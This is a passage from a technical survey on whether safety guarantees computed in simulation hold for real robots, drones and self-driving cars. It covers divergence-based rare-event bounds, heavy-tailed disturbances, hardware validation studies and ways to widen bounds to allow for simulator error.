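Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy learns by trial and error, has a standard result on this accumulation. It is called the simulation lemma, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The lemma concerns a policy's value, meaning the total reward it collects when each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ works as an effective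 number of steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both systems, and the next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, then

$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The error can thus grow with the square of the effective number of steps, $1/(1-\gamma)$. One factor comes from the number of steps at which a deviation can occur, and the other from the reward lost after it.

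Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the possible error in value because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Their replacement bound is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$. With $\gamma=0.995$, there are 200 effective steps and the value is at most 200. A modelling error of 0.001 per step then gives 39.8 under the old bound and 33.2 under the new one. With an error of 0.01 per step, the old bound is 398, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible value, and the new one is 133.

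The paper also proves that no better bound exists without further information. Its two-state example translates easily to the drone. Suppose the simulated drone never fails, while the real one has a 0.001 chance of permanent rotor failure at each step. The real drone then has an 18% chance of failing within 200 steps.

Other errors accumulate more slowly. The 1-centimetre disturbances partly mask a constant offset of 0.025 millimetres, so over 200 steps the distance between whole rollouts is about 0.014 rather than 0.18. That is still about 200 times more than the drone's certificate could tolerate.

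*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies the lemma to safety. A policy incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as exceeding a speed limit, and its expected total cost must stay below a limit. The policy can meet a stricter limit in simulation to make up for the simulator's error. With the numbers above and a cost of at most 1 per step, the simulated limit would have to be 39.8 lower than the real one. If the real limit is below 39.8, this argument can't guarantee that a policy meets it, even if the policy has no simulated cost. The paper uses the gap only to analyse how much real data its safety test will need, and the test's guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's quality.

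### Why a small average discrepancy is no comfort

*What's in a ball?* (2015) calls the Kullback-Leibler divergence the most prominent measure of this kind in the literature. The divergence is the average, over real outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's real probability to its simulated probability.

Because it is an average, a huge ratio on a rare outcome contributes little. Suppose a failure has probability $p$ in simulation and $q$ in reality. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, restate a known argument that the smallest divergence consistent with these two numbers is

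$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This minimum occurs when the ratio is the same for all failures and the same for all successes, because variation within either group would increase the divergence. With $p$ at 1 in a million and $q$ at 1 in 1,000, the first term is 0.0069 and the second is −0.0010. A divergence of about 0.006 can therefore allow failures to become a thousand times as frequent. The divergence is small because the ratio of 1,000, whose logarithm is 6.9, applies to only one real flight in 1,000.

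A divergence of 0.006 would hardly alarm a tester, since the 10% error in the wind has a divergence of 0.0097. For the drone, a divergence of 0.0097 allows a failure probability of up to 280 in 100,000, 20 times the actual 14 in 100,000.

Making the policy safer in simulation barely lowers the real failure probability that a given modelling error permits. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that for a fixed small divergence $\rho$, the permitted real probability shrinks only like $\rho/\ln(1/p)$ as the simulated probability $p$ falls. If the simulated failure probability fell from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion, a divergence of 0.006 would still permit about 1 real failure in 3,100 flights.

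### Measures that limit rare events

A measure that controls rare failures has to give more weight to large ratios. Rényi divergences do this by averaging a power of the ratio instead of its logarithm. Let $M_\alpha$ be the average, over simulated outcomes, of the ratio raised to the power $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ above 1, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is the logarithm of $M_\alpha$, up to a constant factor. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, building on *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013), derive an inequality that amounts to

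$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}}^{\,1-1/\alpha}\; M_\alpha^{\,1/\alpha}$$

For the 10% wind error and $\alpha=5$, $M_\alpha$ is 1.71 and the inequality gives an upper bound of 28 failures in 100,000, about nine times the simulated probability and twice the actual one. The tightest bound, 25 in 100,000, comes from an $\alpha$ of about 5.5. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the ratio from 1, lies in between. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the highest failure probability possible for a given $\chi^2$ is exactly $p+\sqrt{\chi^2 p(1-p)}$.

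| Measure of the 10% wind error | Size | Failures it permits in 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.046 | 4,600 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0097 | 280 |
| Chi-squared | 0.023 | 88 |
| Rényi, order 5 | 0.027 | 28 |
| Actual failures | | 14 |

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain how the Kullback-Leibler and Rényi results differ. The mean of the log-ratio is enough to bound an ordinary average, but bounding the probability of a rare event requires control over all the log-ratio's moments. The Kullback-Leibler bound can still be tighter for common events, so they recommend computing both bounds and using the smaller.

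Dupuis and colleagues also use these ideas to find which parameters matter. Their sensitivity index is the relative change in a rare event's probability per unit change in a parameter. For the drone and the spread of the wind, the index is 17, so a very small error in the spread produces a relative error 17 times as large in the failure probability. A classical Cramér-Rao-type bound shows only that the index is at most 250, because that bound grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$ as the event's probability $p$ falls. Dupuis and colleagues derive a bound of 24, which holds for every event at least as likely as the chosen one. An engineer can therefore identify parameters that have little effect without running a separate rare-event simulation for each kind of failure.

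The usefulness of the Rényi inequality depends on how well the tester knows the real tail. If the real gusts follow the Student t distribution and the simulated ones the normal, $M_\alpha$ is infinite for every $\alpha$ above 1 and the inequality gives no bound. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.047 in that case, about five times its value for the 10% error, although the drone fails 56 times as often in reality as in simulation. *What's in a ball?* concludes that Kullback-Leibler divergence admits too wide a range of alternatives, and that the family related to Rényi's is too restrictive. All these divergences except total variation are also infinite if an event that can happen in reality, such as a bird attack, has zero probability in the simulator.

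Limiting a modelling error by physical distance also constrains the probability of a rare failure poorly. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the typical distance outcomes would have to move to turn one into the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) shows that, for normal inputs, the simulated failure probability shrinks exponentially as the failure threshold rises, while the worst-case probability within a fixed Wasserstein distance shrinks no faster than the inverse square of the threshold.

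### Light and heavy tails

The effect of a missing tail depends on how failures arise. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu studied how leaving out the far tail of each input changes the estimated probability that the sum of many independent, identically distributed inputs exceeds a high threshold.

With light-tailed inputs, such as normal ones, a large sum usually comes from many somewhat high inputs. Suppose a drone fails when the sum of ten gusts is four standard deviations above its mean. On average, each gust then needs to be only 1.26 of its own standard deviations above its mean, and ordinary wind records contain plenty of gusts that strong. With heavy-tailed inputs, such as those following a power law, a large sum usually comes from a single enormous input, so a model that excludes such inputs misses most of the failures.

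Huang and colleagues confirmed this numerically by cutting off the top 0.1% of each input's distribution, in cases where the true probability of exceeding the threshold was about 1 in 100,000. The error was larger for heavier tails. For Student t inputs with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom, truncation removed nearly all of the probability of exceeding the threshold.

In other experiments, Huang and colleagues replaced the input distribution with a finite set of measurements, as a tester might when replaying recorded wind. For sums of ten inputs and a true probability of about 1 in 100,000, estimates from 1,000 measurements were centred near the truth when the inputs were light-tailed. With heavy-tailed inputs, it took about a million measurements to do as well, and estimates from fewer were usually far too low. The bootstrap, a standard way to gauge uncertainty by resampling the data, greatly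 understated the uncertainty for heavy tails, even when the number of measurements approached one divided by the failure probability. They recommend first estimating how heavy the tail is and, if it is heavy, collecting far more measurements than one divided by the failure probability.

The result for light tails doesn't carry over to the original drone, which fails in a single extreme gust. A record of 1,000 normal gusts has only a 3% chance of containing one beyond four standard deviations, so a simulator that replays the record would usually produce no failures. Adding up many inputs doesn't correct a wrong spread either. If each of the ten gusts is 10% more variable than simulated, their sum is too, and the failure probability again rises from 3.2 to 14 in 100,000.

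### What ordinary data say about the tail

A tester can measure the spread of the wind fairly easily. For $n$ independent gusts from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 10% for 50 gusts and 2% for 1,250. If the true standard deviation were 2% larger than the estimate, the drone's failure probability would be 4.4 in 100,000 instead of 3.2, and the certificate would still hold.

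The calculation assumes that the wind is normally distributed, and the same data can barely test that assumption. Among 500 independent gusts, a normal distribution produces an average of 0.016 beyond four standard deviations, and the Student t produces 0.9. The chance of seeing none is 98% under the normal distribution and 41% under the Student t, so seeing none is only weak evidence about which is right. To show with 95% confidence that such gusts occur at most once in 10,000, without assuming any distribution, the tester would need 29,956 independent readings without one, as in the zero-failure test.

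Wind readings are much easier to collect than flight data, since a weather station can record gusts for years without risking a drone. But gusts in the same storm aren't independent, so the station has to record many storms, not just many gusts. Flight logs are a worse source of wind data, because operators ground their drones when they expect a storm.

Extreme value theory extrapolates by fitting a standard family of curves to the largest observations. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) warns that the assumptions behind such extrapolation are difficult or impossible to verify. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the method helped somewhat but could also add its own bias.

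Birrell and colleagues show how a tester might bound a failure rate with very little tail data. They fitted a curve to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, few of which had failed early, although early failures influence the average failure rate most. The fitted curve gave a rate of 0.00153 per charging cycle. When they allowed for alternatives in which early failures were more common, the upper bound was 0.00194, or 27% higher. This bound depends on their judgement about which tails were plausible.

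### Where moderate errors matter little

A moderate modelling error has a limited effect when failures are fairly common. Curcio and colleagues certified their drone policy at a limit of 1%. Suppose such a policy fails in 0.5% of simulated flights because of normally distributed gusts. If the spread of real gusts is 10% larger than in the simulation, the failure probability rises to 0.96%, which is still within the limit. To stay within a limit of 1 in 10,000 despite the same error, a policy would need a simulated failure probability of at most about a fifth of the limit, or about a twelfth for a limit of 1 in a million.

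These margins look demanding as probabilities but are modest in physical terms. If the real wind is 10% more variable than the simulated wind, a policy that can handle gusts of 4.4 simulated standard deviations instead of 4 has the same failure probability as the original policy had in simulation. A drone that can handle 6 standard deviations fails about once in a billion simulated flights. If the real wind is 20% more variable, it fails 290 times in a billion, which is less than 1/300 of a limit of 1 in 10,000. An engineer with that much margin doesn't need to know the spread of the wind precisely. The shape of the tail still matters, because in Student t wind even this drone fails 29 times in 100,000 flights, nearly three times the limit.

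## What happened when simulated safety results were checked on hardware?

A tester who doesn't know the size of the modelling error can run the policy on the physical machine and compare the results. The comparison might show that simulated failures also happen in reality, that policies which do better in simulation also do better in reality, or that the failure probability is the same in both. Only agreement on the failure probability supports a safety bound, because a simulator can reproduce individual crashes and rank policies correctly while getting the probability badly wrong. But recurring failures and rankings take far fewer real trials to check, and most of the evidence concerns them.

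### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, re-ran simulated failures of a self-driving car on a test track. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates partway across and walks on. Cases differ in how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the track and ran the same driving software as the real car, the open-source system Apollo. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

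Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 random cases, of which about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven cases and tested them on the track in 23 runs, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation were safe. Choosing cases in simulation worked well for finding real failures. By comparison, if the simulated failure rate of 2% held on the track, a tester driving random cases would see about one failure in 50 runs.

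The same percentages are much less reassuring about the failure probability, because nearly all cases are safe in simulation. If 1 in 15 of those safe cases failed on the track, as in these runs, and 5 in 8 of the unsafe ones did, the real failure probability would be about 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated 2%. That estimate is probably too high, since two thirds of the safe runs came from cases picked for being close to failure. Only five runs tested comfortably safe cases, which is too few to tell how much too high it is.

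Individual runs also varied a lot. In the one case that was safe in simulation but not on the track, the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian. On the track, the closest distances were 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 metres. Some of this variation came from the test equipment, because a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To account for this, Fremont and colleagues fed the pedestrian's recorded timing from four runs back into the simulator and compared the car's paths again. The worst deviations still averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that combines errors in place and time. The safest of the seven simulated cases cleared the 2.5-metre limit by only 3.45 metres. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

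A failure can also recur for a different reason. In one run of an unsafe case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another run of the same case, Apollo detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and overtaking.

One safe run does not establish that similar situations are safe. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots and found that most lack a property they call determinacy. An autopilot without it can complete a manoeuvre from the beginning but fail when it starts partway through the same manoeuvre.

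### Searching recorded drives for simulated failures

Track tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching recordings of real drives for the failure scenario instead. If the search finds a match, the tester can feed the real camera images to the driving software and see whether it makes the same mistake.

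The tester writes the scenario as a short program, for example "a car follows its lane, then changes lane to avoid a stationary car ahead". The algorithm works on labels that record where each road user was and what it was doing, rather than on the images themselves. It tries every way of assigning the recorded road users to those in the program. For each assignment, it checks step by step whether the program could have produced the recorded behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports a match exactly when the labels contain one.

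The algorithm was right 80% of the time on four scenarios with five videos each. Its mistakes came from faulty labels, such as one that described a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when it only turned left. The search also slows down sharply as the number of road users grows, and with eight it exceeded the 10-second time limit.

Kim and colleagues tested only the search. They didn't run any driving software on the videos it found, so the study doesn't show how many simulated failures recur on real data. Also, once the software steers differently from the recorded car, the video no longer matches what the car's cameras would capture. Replaying a video can therefore show that the software misses a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have recovered in time.

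### Policies in the right order

Robotics researchers often want to know which of several policies is best, so they check whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot-arm tests from 2024, introduced a measure that many later studies use, the mean maximum rank violation. With $R_i$ as the real success rate of policy $i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

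For each policy, this metric finds the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real performance among those pairs. It then averages these values over all $n$ policies. A score of zero means that the simulator ranks no pair in the wrong order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that an ordinary rank correlation, unlike this metric, ignores how far apart the misranked policies are in real performance.

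*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares SIMPLER's simulated ranking of five policies with their published real ranking and finds only moderate agreement, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so SIMPLER ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly and reversed two. A random ordering of five policies would do at least this well 12% of the time.

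Some newer simulators are learned video models, which predict camera images instead of computing physics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind trained its video generator Veo further on robot recordings. The model predicts the next images from the current images of a robot's four cameras and the robot's planned movements. The policy then responds to the predicted images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. The team compared eight policies for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, running each both in the video model and in reality. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. They were also too low when the team changed the background, added toys as distractions or swapped in unfamiliar objects, although the best policy's predicted and real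 rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these changes. Paired trials like these can also be used to correct a simulated estimate.

The team also used the video model to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still in the way. Both failures recurred in reality with props, as failures did on the test track, but the team doesn't report how many predicted failures didn't recur. The video model also makes errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

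Other recent studies also found that simulation ranked policies well but predicted their success rates less accurately. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success for all but one combination of policy and task, but the policies compared the same way in both. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) was more accurate, with an average prediction error of 2.41 points. Its only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

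The samples are often tiny. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking on a single task with three policies, of which two succeeded both in simulation and on hardware and one failed in both. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, too few for stable rankings, so it pooled 16 results across tasks before computing the correlation. Pooling can overstate how well a simulator ranks methods. If some tasks are hard both in simulation and on hardware and others are easy in both, the pooled correlation can be high even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within every task.

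A perfect ranking is compatible with a tenfold error in the failure rate, as these four invented policies show:

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 2% |
| B | 0.3% | 3% |
| C | 0.4% | 4% |
| D | 0.5% | 5% |

The four policies rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1 and the mean maximum rank violation is zero. The Pearson correlation is also 1, because each real rate is exactly ten times the simulated one. But with a limit of 1%, all four policies would pass in simulation and exceed it in reality.

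*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on simulated surgical robots, reports a mean bias error of 3.15 percentage points for four policies, meaning that simulated success rates were on average that much higher than the real ones. This is only slightly more than the average deviation of 2.41 points in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. An error of two or three points matters little when distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one, but it is larger than the entire failure rate allowed under a 1% limit.

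### Certified policies on real machines

Curcio and colleagues, who certified their neural policies at a 1% limit with 99% confidence, also ran them on a physical cart-pole (a cart on a rail that has to balance a pole) and on a quadrotor in an indoor flight cage. The certificate applies to start states drawn evenly from a stated region. Their method starts with a small region where a conventional linear controller is mathematically proven to be stable, then enlarges it in stages, retraining and reverifying the policy each time.

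The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the initial one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. The difference can be explained by the number of state dimensions, which is four for the cart-pole and 12 for the quadrotor. Stretching a region by 57% along every axis would multiply its volume by about 6.1 in four dimensions and by 224 in 12.

Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller with two neural policies, one trained with noise in its sensor readings and motor commands. They tested all three with and without a powerful fan blowing on the machine. The cart started 10, 20 or 28 centimetres from its target, and each run lasted 20 seconds. All three controllers kept the pole nearly upright in every reported setting. The noise-trained policy settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, even with the fan on, while the other neural policy took 14 to 20 seconds.

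The three controllers had to fly the quadrotor through a series of waypoints. They performed about equally well in Gazebo, a second simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real machine. On the real drone, the noise-trained policy flew most smoothly and tracked its course best, with and without the fan. The other neural policy was faster but less stable. The linear controller was slow, and it failed with the fan on. Its proof of stability holds only for a simplified linear model of the drone, and Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of the fan and the mismatch between that model and the real drone.

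They also tested early policies, which had passed verification for the initial region only. Several of these failed, but not all on hardware:

| Controller | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | Real quadrotor, fan on | Failed |
| Early cart-pole policy | Not stated, probably hardware | Didn't stabilise |
| Early cart-pole policy, noise-trained | Not stated, probably hardware | Finished, but less stably than the final version |
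| Early quadrotor policy | Gazebo simulator | Didn't finish the course |
| Early quadrotor policy, noise-trained | Gazebo simulator | Crashed before the end |

The early quadrotor policies show that a policy certified in one simulator can fail in another, even before hardware testing. These failures don't establish that a certificate was false, because Curcio and colleagues don't state whether the trials began inside the verified region, and a waypoint course differs from the verified task. Each time the target changes, the drone begins a new leg from its current state rather than from one sampled uniformly from the verified region.

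From these comparisons, Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for successful transfer. That may be right, but the final policies had also trained for longer than the early ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The most informative comparison would have been between the certified policies and the four reinforcement-learning policies per machine that failed verification, which had simulated violation rates between 2.6% and 48% on the initial regions. None of the failed policies was tested on hardware, so we don't know whether they would have done worse there.

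The successful trials can't confirm the 1% limit either, because Curcio and colleagues don't report a failure rate on hardware. The cart-pole results cover six settings per controller. A policy that failed in 10% of runs would complete six runs without a failure 53% of the time.

### An octorotor in real wind

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, measured how far a drone strayed from its planned route in simulation and in reality. The drone had eight propellers and weighed about 10 kilograms, and a learned policy corrected its velocity to counteract the wind. They flew it outdoors five times, on four short courses and one long one. They then estimated the wind from how the drone drifted while hovering, and simulated the same courses in that wind with added turbulence.

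| | Average distance from route | Largest distance | Time more than 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Short course, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Long course, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |
| Long course, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |

The real flights strayed a little more than twice as far as the simulated ones. Whether that is a safety failure depends on the requirement. No flight strayed more than 5 metres, which Coursey and colleagues consider safe enough for many uses, though the long flight came within about a centimetre of that limit. All five real flights would fail a 2-metre limit, whereas the simulated flights on the short course stayed within it. The figures for the short course are averages, but each of the four real flights there must have strayed at least 3.4 metres, because their average maximum was 4.62 metres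 and none exceeded 5.

Coursey and colleagues trace much of the gap to how the drone's heading was set. The simulated drone always faced the same way, but the autopilot on the real one turned it towards the next waypoint. Such headings were rare in the policy's training, which may have made its wind estimates less accurate. Simulating more turbulence would not have revealed this, because the simulation misrepresented the autopilot's behaviour.

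Five flights are too few to estimate a failure probability. Even for the 5-metre limit, which no flight exceeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 45%. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) also measured a gap between simulation and hardware, but in a walking robot's expected performance margin rather than its failure probability.

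### Predicted and observed crash rates

Driverless cars should offer the best test of simulated failure rates because they cover enough miles for their real crash rates to be measured. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, compared crash rates in simulated traffic with real ones. They trained a network on recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and the typical size of the prediction error. The simulator adds a random error to the predicted acceleration at every step. They varied only the shape of the distribution from which these errors are drawn.

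Simulated human drivers with normally distributed errors covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. Real drivers crash about twice per million miles, so there should have been about 70 crashes. The simulation produced too few because, in the recordings, errors of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as frequent as a normal distribution predicts. Even the heavier-tailed Student t distribution was off by about a factor of ten.

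Chen and colleagues then replaced the normal curve with a power law, whose tail is much heavier.

| | Simulated crashes per million miles, power law | Real crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.1 | about 2 |
| Driverless cars | 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The differences are not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the rates match, because the figure for human drivers appears to rest on only about four simulated crashes, judging from the reported test statistic. Four crashes are compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The simulated driverless cars also follow a statistical model of how vehicles in a Waymo dataset moved, rather than running any company's driving software, so the comparison tests a model of traffic and not a safety bound for a policy.

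Other studies either give no real-world figure to compare with the simulated one or fit the simulator to real data. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates that the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 simulated miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, but gives no real crash rate for Autoware. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts the human errors in its simulated traffic until the frequency of each crash type matches real statistics. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but because the simulator was fitted to those statistics, matching them can't count as evidence that it would predict the crash rate of a new driving policy.

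### How many real runs would test a bound

None of these studies ran a certified policy on hardware often enough to test whether its bound held. For a limit of 1%, 100 real runs would be enough to detect a large violation. Four or more failures would be good evidence against the bound, because a policy that met the limit would produce that many less than 2% of the time. If the real failure probability were 10%, this test would detect the violation 99% of the time, but if it were 3%, the test would miss it about two times in three. At the pace of the track tests with the pedestrian dummy, 100 runs would take a crew of eight about two days of driving.

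A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs is much harder to test. Completing 500 real runs takes ten days on the track. A single failure in those runs would be evidence that the policy exceeds the limit, since a policy that met it would have less than a 5% chance of any failure. But a policy that failed ten times as often as the limit allows would still have a 61% chance of completing all 500 runs without a failure.

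## Can a bound be widened to cover the simulator's error?

A tester who can't run the real system enough times to check a simulated bound could widen the bound by an allowance for the simulator's error. If the allowance is at least as large as the error, the widened bound holds for the real system.

Vincent and colleagues show how to do this for each of their bounds. Suppose every rollout has a cost, such as the distance the drone drifts. For each cost level $x$, let $F_{\text{sim}}(x)$ be the probability that a simulated rollout costs at most $x$, and $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ the same probability for a real one. They measure the simulator's error by the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest amount by which the first exceeds the second:

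$$\sup_x\,\big[F_{\text{sim}}(x)-F_{\text{real}}(x)\big]$$

This distance counts only harmful differences. It is zero if high costs are no more common in reality than in simulation, and it never exceeds the total variation distance.

When the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the distance is $p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}$, or zero if the real system fails less often. A tester who assumes the distance is at most $a$ adds $a$ to the failure bound. With $a=5\%$, a bound of 1% becomes 6%. A tester who knows the distance precisely needs to add only that amount. In wind 10% more variable than simulated, the example drone fails about 11 more times per 100,000 flights than in simulation. Adding this difference raises its certified limit from 10 to 21 in 100,000, which holds for the real drone and is still useful.

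For value-at-risk, the tester bounds a higher level of the simulated cost. If $a$ is 2%, the drift that real flights stay within 95% of the time is at most the drift that simulated flights stay within 97% of the time. For conditional value-at-risk, the allowance moves weight to the largest possible cost. If $a$ is 1% and the tester wants the average drift over the worst 5% of flights, a fifth of those flights count as if they had drifted as far as physically possible. If that limit is 20 metres, this raises the bound by up to 4 metres. Once $a$ reaches 5%, the bound equals the limit, however many rollouts the tester runs.

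Vincent and colleagues also calculate how much confidence remains if the tester makes no allowance for the simulator's error. Suppose the tester runs 59 simulated flights and uses the largest drift as a 95% confidence bound on the 95% value-at-risk. If the distance between the simulator and the real system is 2%, the guaranteed confidence falls to 83%. With 1,000 flights the bound is tighter, but the guaranteed confidence falls to about 6%.

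Tests of these formulas in the MuJoCo simulator varied the amount of random noise in a robot's start state. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the value-at-risk bound held at least as often as the formula predicted. It held more often than predicted when the noise was reduced, because high costs became rarer. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the tests used allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points on the failure bound. The bound kept its stated confidence whenever the increase in failures was within the allowance. One MuJoCo noise setting stood in for the simulator and the others for reality, so the tests confirm the statistics but provide no evidence about how large the allowance should be for a physical robot.

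### Where the allowance comes from

Vincent and colleagues concede that specifying $a$ "may be challenging". The direct way is to run the physical machine and compare its costs with the simulated ones. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, after $n$ real runs, the observed curve $F_{\text{real}}$ is too high by more than $\varepsilon$ at some cost level with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping this error within 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 15,000 runs, which would take 300 days at the pedestrian track tests' pace of 50 runs a day.

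By comparison, 299 real runs without a failure are enough to bound the real failure probability at 1% without a simulator, and they would take six days. The gap widens for stricter limits. To bring the error down to 1 in 10,000, the inequality requires about 150 million real runs, whereas 29,956 real runs without a failure are enough to establish that limit directly.

The 15,000 runs do provide more information, because they bound the whole cost curve at once. A tester could use them for any drift limit, or for value-at-risk at any level. But if the only question is how often the machine fails, this indirect method has no advantage. The simulated failure probability is easy to estimate precisely, and the real one is that number plus the gap. Anyone who knows the gap therefore already knows the real failure probability, and an upper limit on one gives an upper limit on the other.

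An allowance for the simulator's error is useful only if it comes from a source other than real failure counts for the same policy. An engineer might derive it from known sensor tolerances or from one-step prediction errors measured on the hardware. A gap between simulation and reality measured on an earlier policy is a weaker basis, since a new policy may depend on the part of the simulator that is wrong.

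### Worst case over an ambiguity set

The allowance can also be applied to the conditions a machine meets rather than to its performance. The tester then computes the highest failure probability over an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution of conditions within a chosen distance of the simulator's. Testers can measure wind without flying a drone, so they don't necessarily need data on rare crashes to choose that distance.

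Ahn and colleagues compute this worst case for the Wasserstein distance. In their version, the average squared distance that outcomes move may be at most $r^2$, where $r$ is the radius. Imagine an opponent who has this much movement to spend and wants as many failures as possible. The cheapest way is to take the conditions that are already closest to failure and push them just over the edge. The worst case therefore equals the simulated probability of landing within some distance $u$ of the failure region, where $u$ uses up the whole budget:

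$$\mathbb E\big[d(X)^2\,;\ d(X)\le u\big]=r^2$$

Here $X$ is a randomly drawn condition, $d(X)$ is its distance from the failure region, and the expectation counts only conditions with $d(X)\le u$.

For the example drone, wind that is 10% more variable than simulated is at a distance of 0.1 standard deviations from the simulated wind. With that radius, $u$ is 1.52, so the bound counts every gust above 2.48 standard deviations as a failure, although the drone can handle gusts up to 4. The worst-case failure probability is about 660 in 100,000, which is about 47 times the actual probability of 14 in 100,000 for this wind. Keeping the worst case below 1 in 10,000 would require a radius of about 0.0015 standard deviations.

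Both $u$ and the worst-case probability depend on rare events, so plain sampling is slow. Ahn and colleagues use importance sampling for both:

1. Find the failure point closest to average conditions. For each sample, draw an exponential random number for the direction towards that point and a normal one for every other direction.
2. For a trial value of $u$, use the exponential numbers to place the samples beyond the near edge of the widened failure region. Weight each sample to correct for the change of distribution.
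3. Use the weighted samples to calculate how much of the movement budget this $u$ consumes, and adjust $u$ until it consumes exactly $r^2$.
4. Estimate the worst-case probability from the weights of the samples that fall inside the widened region.

The search in step 3 reuses the same random numbers, so it needs no new samples. Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a fixed, large sample, the relative error of the estimate shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer.

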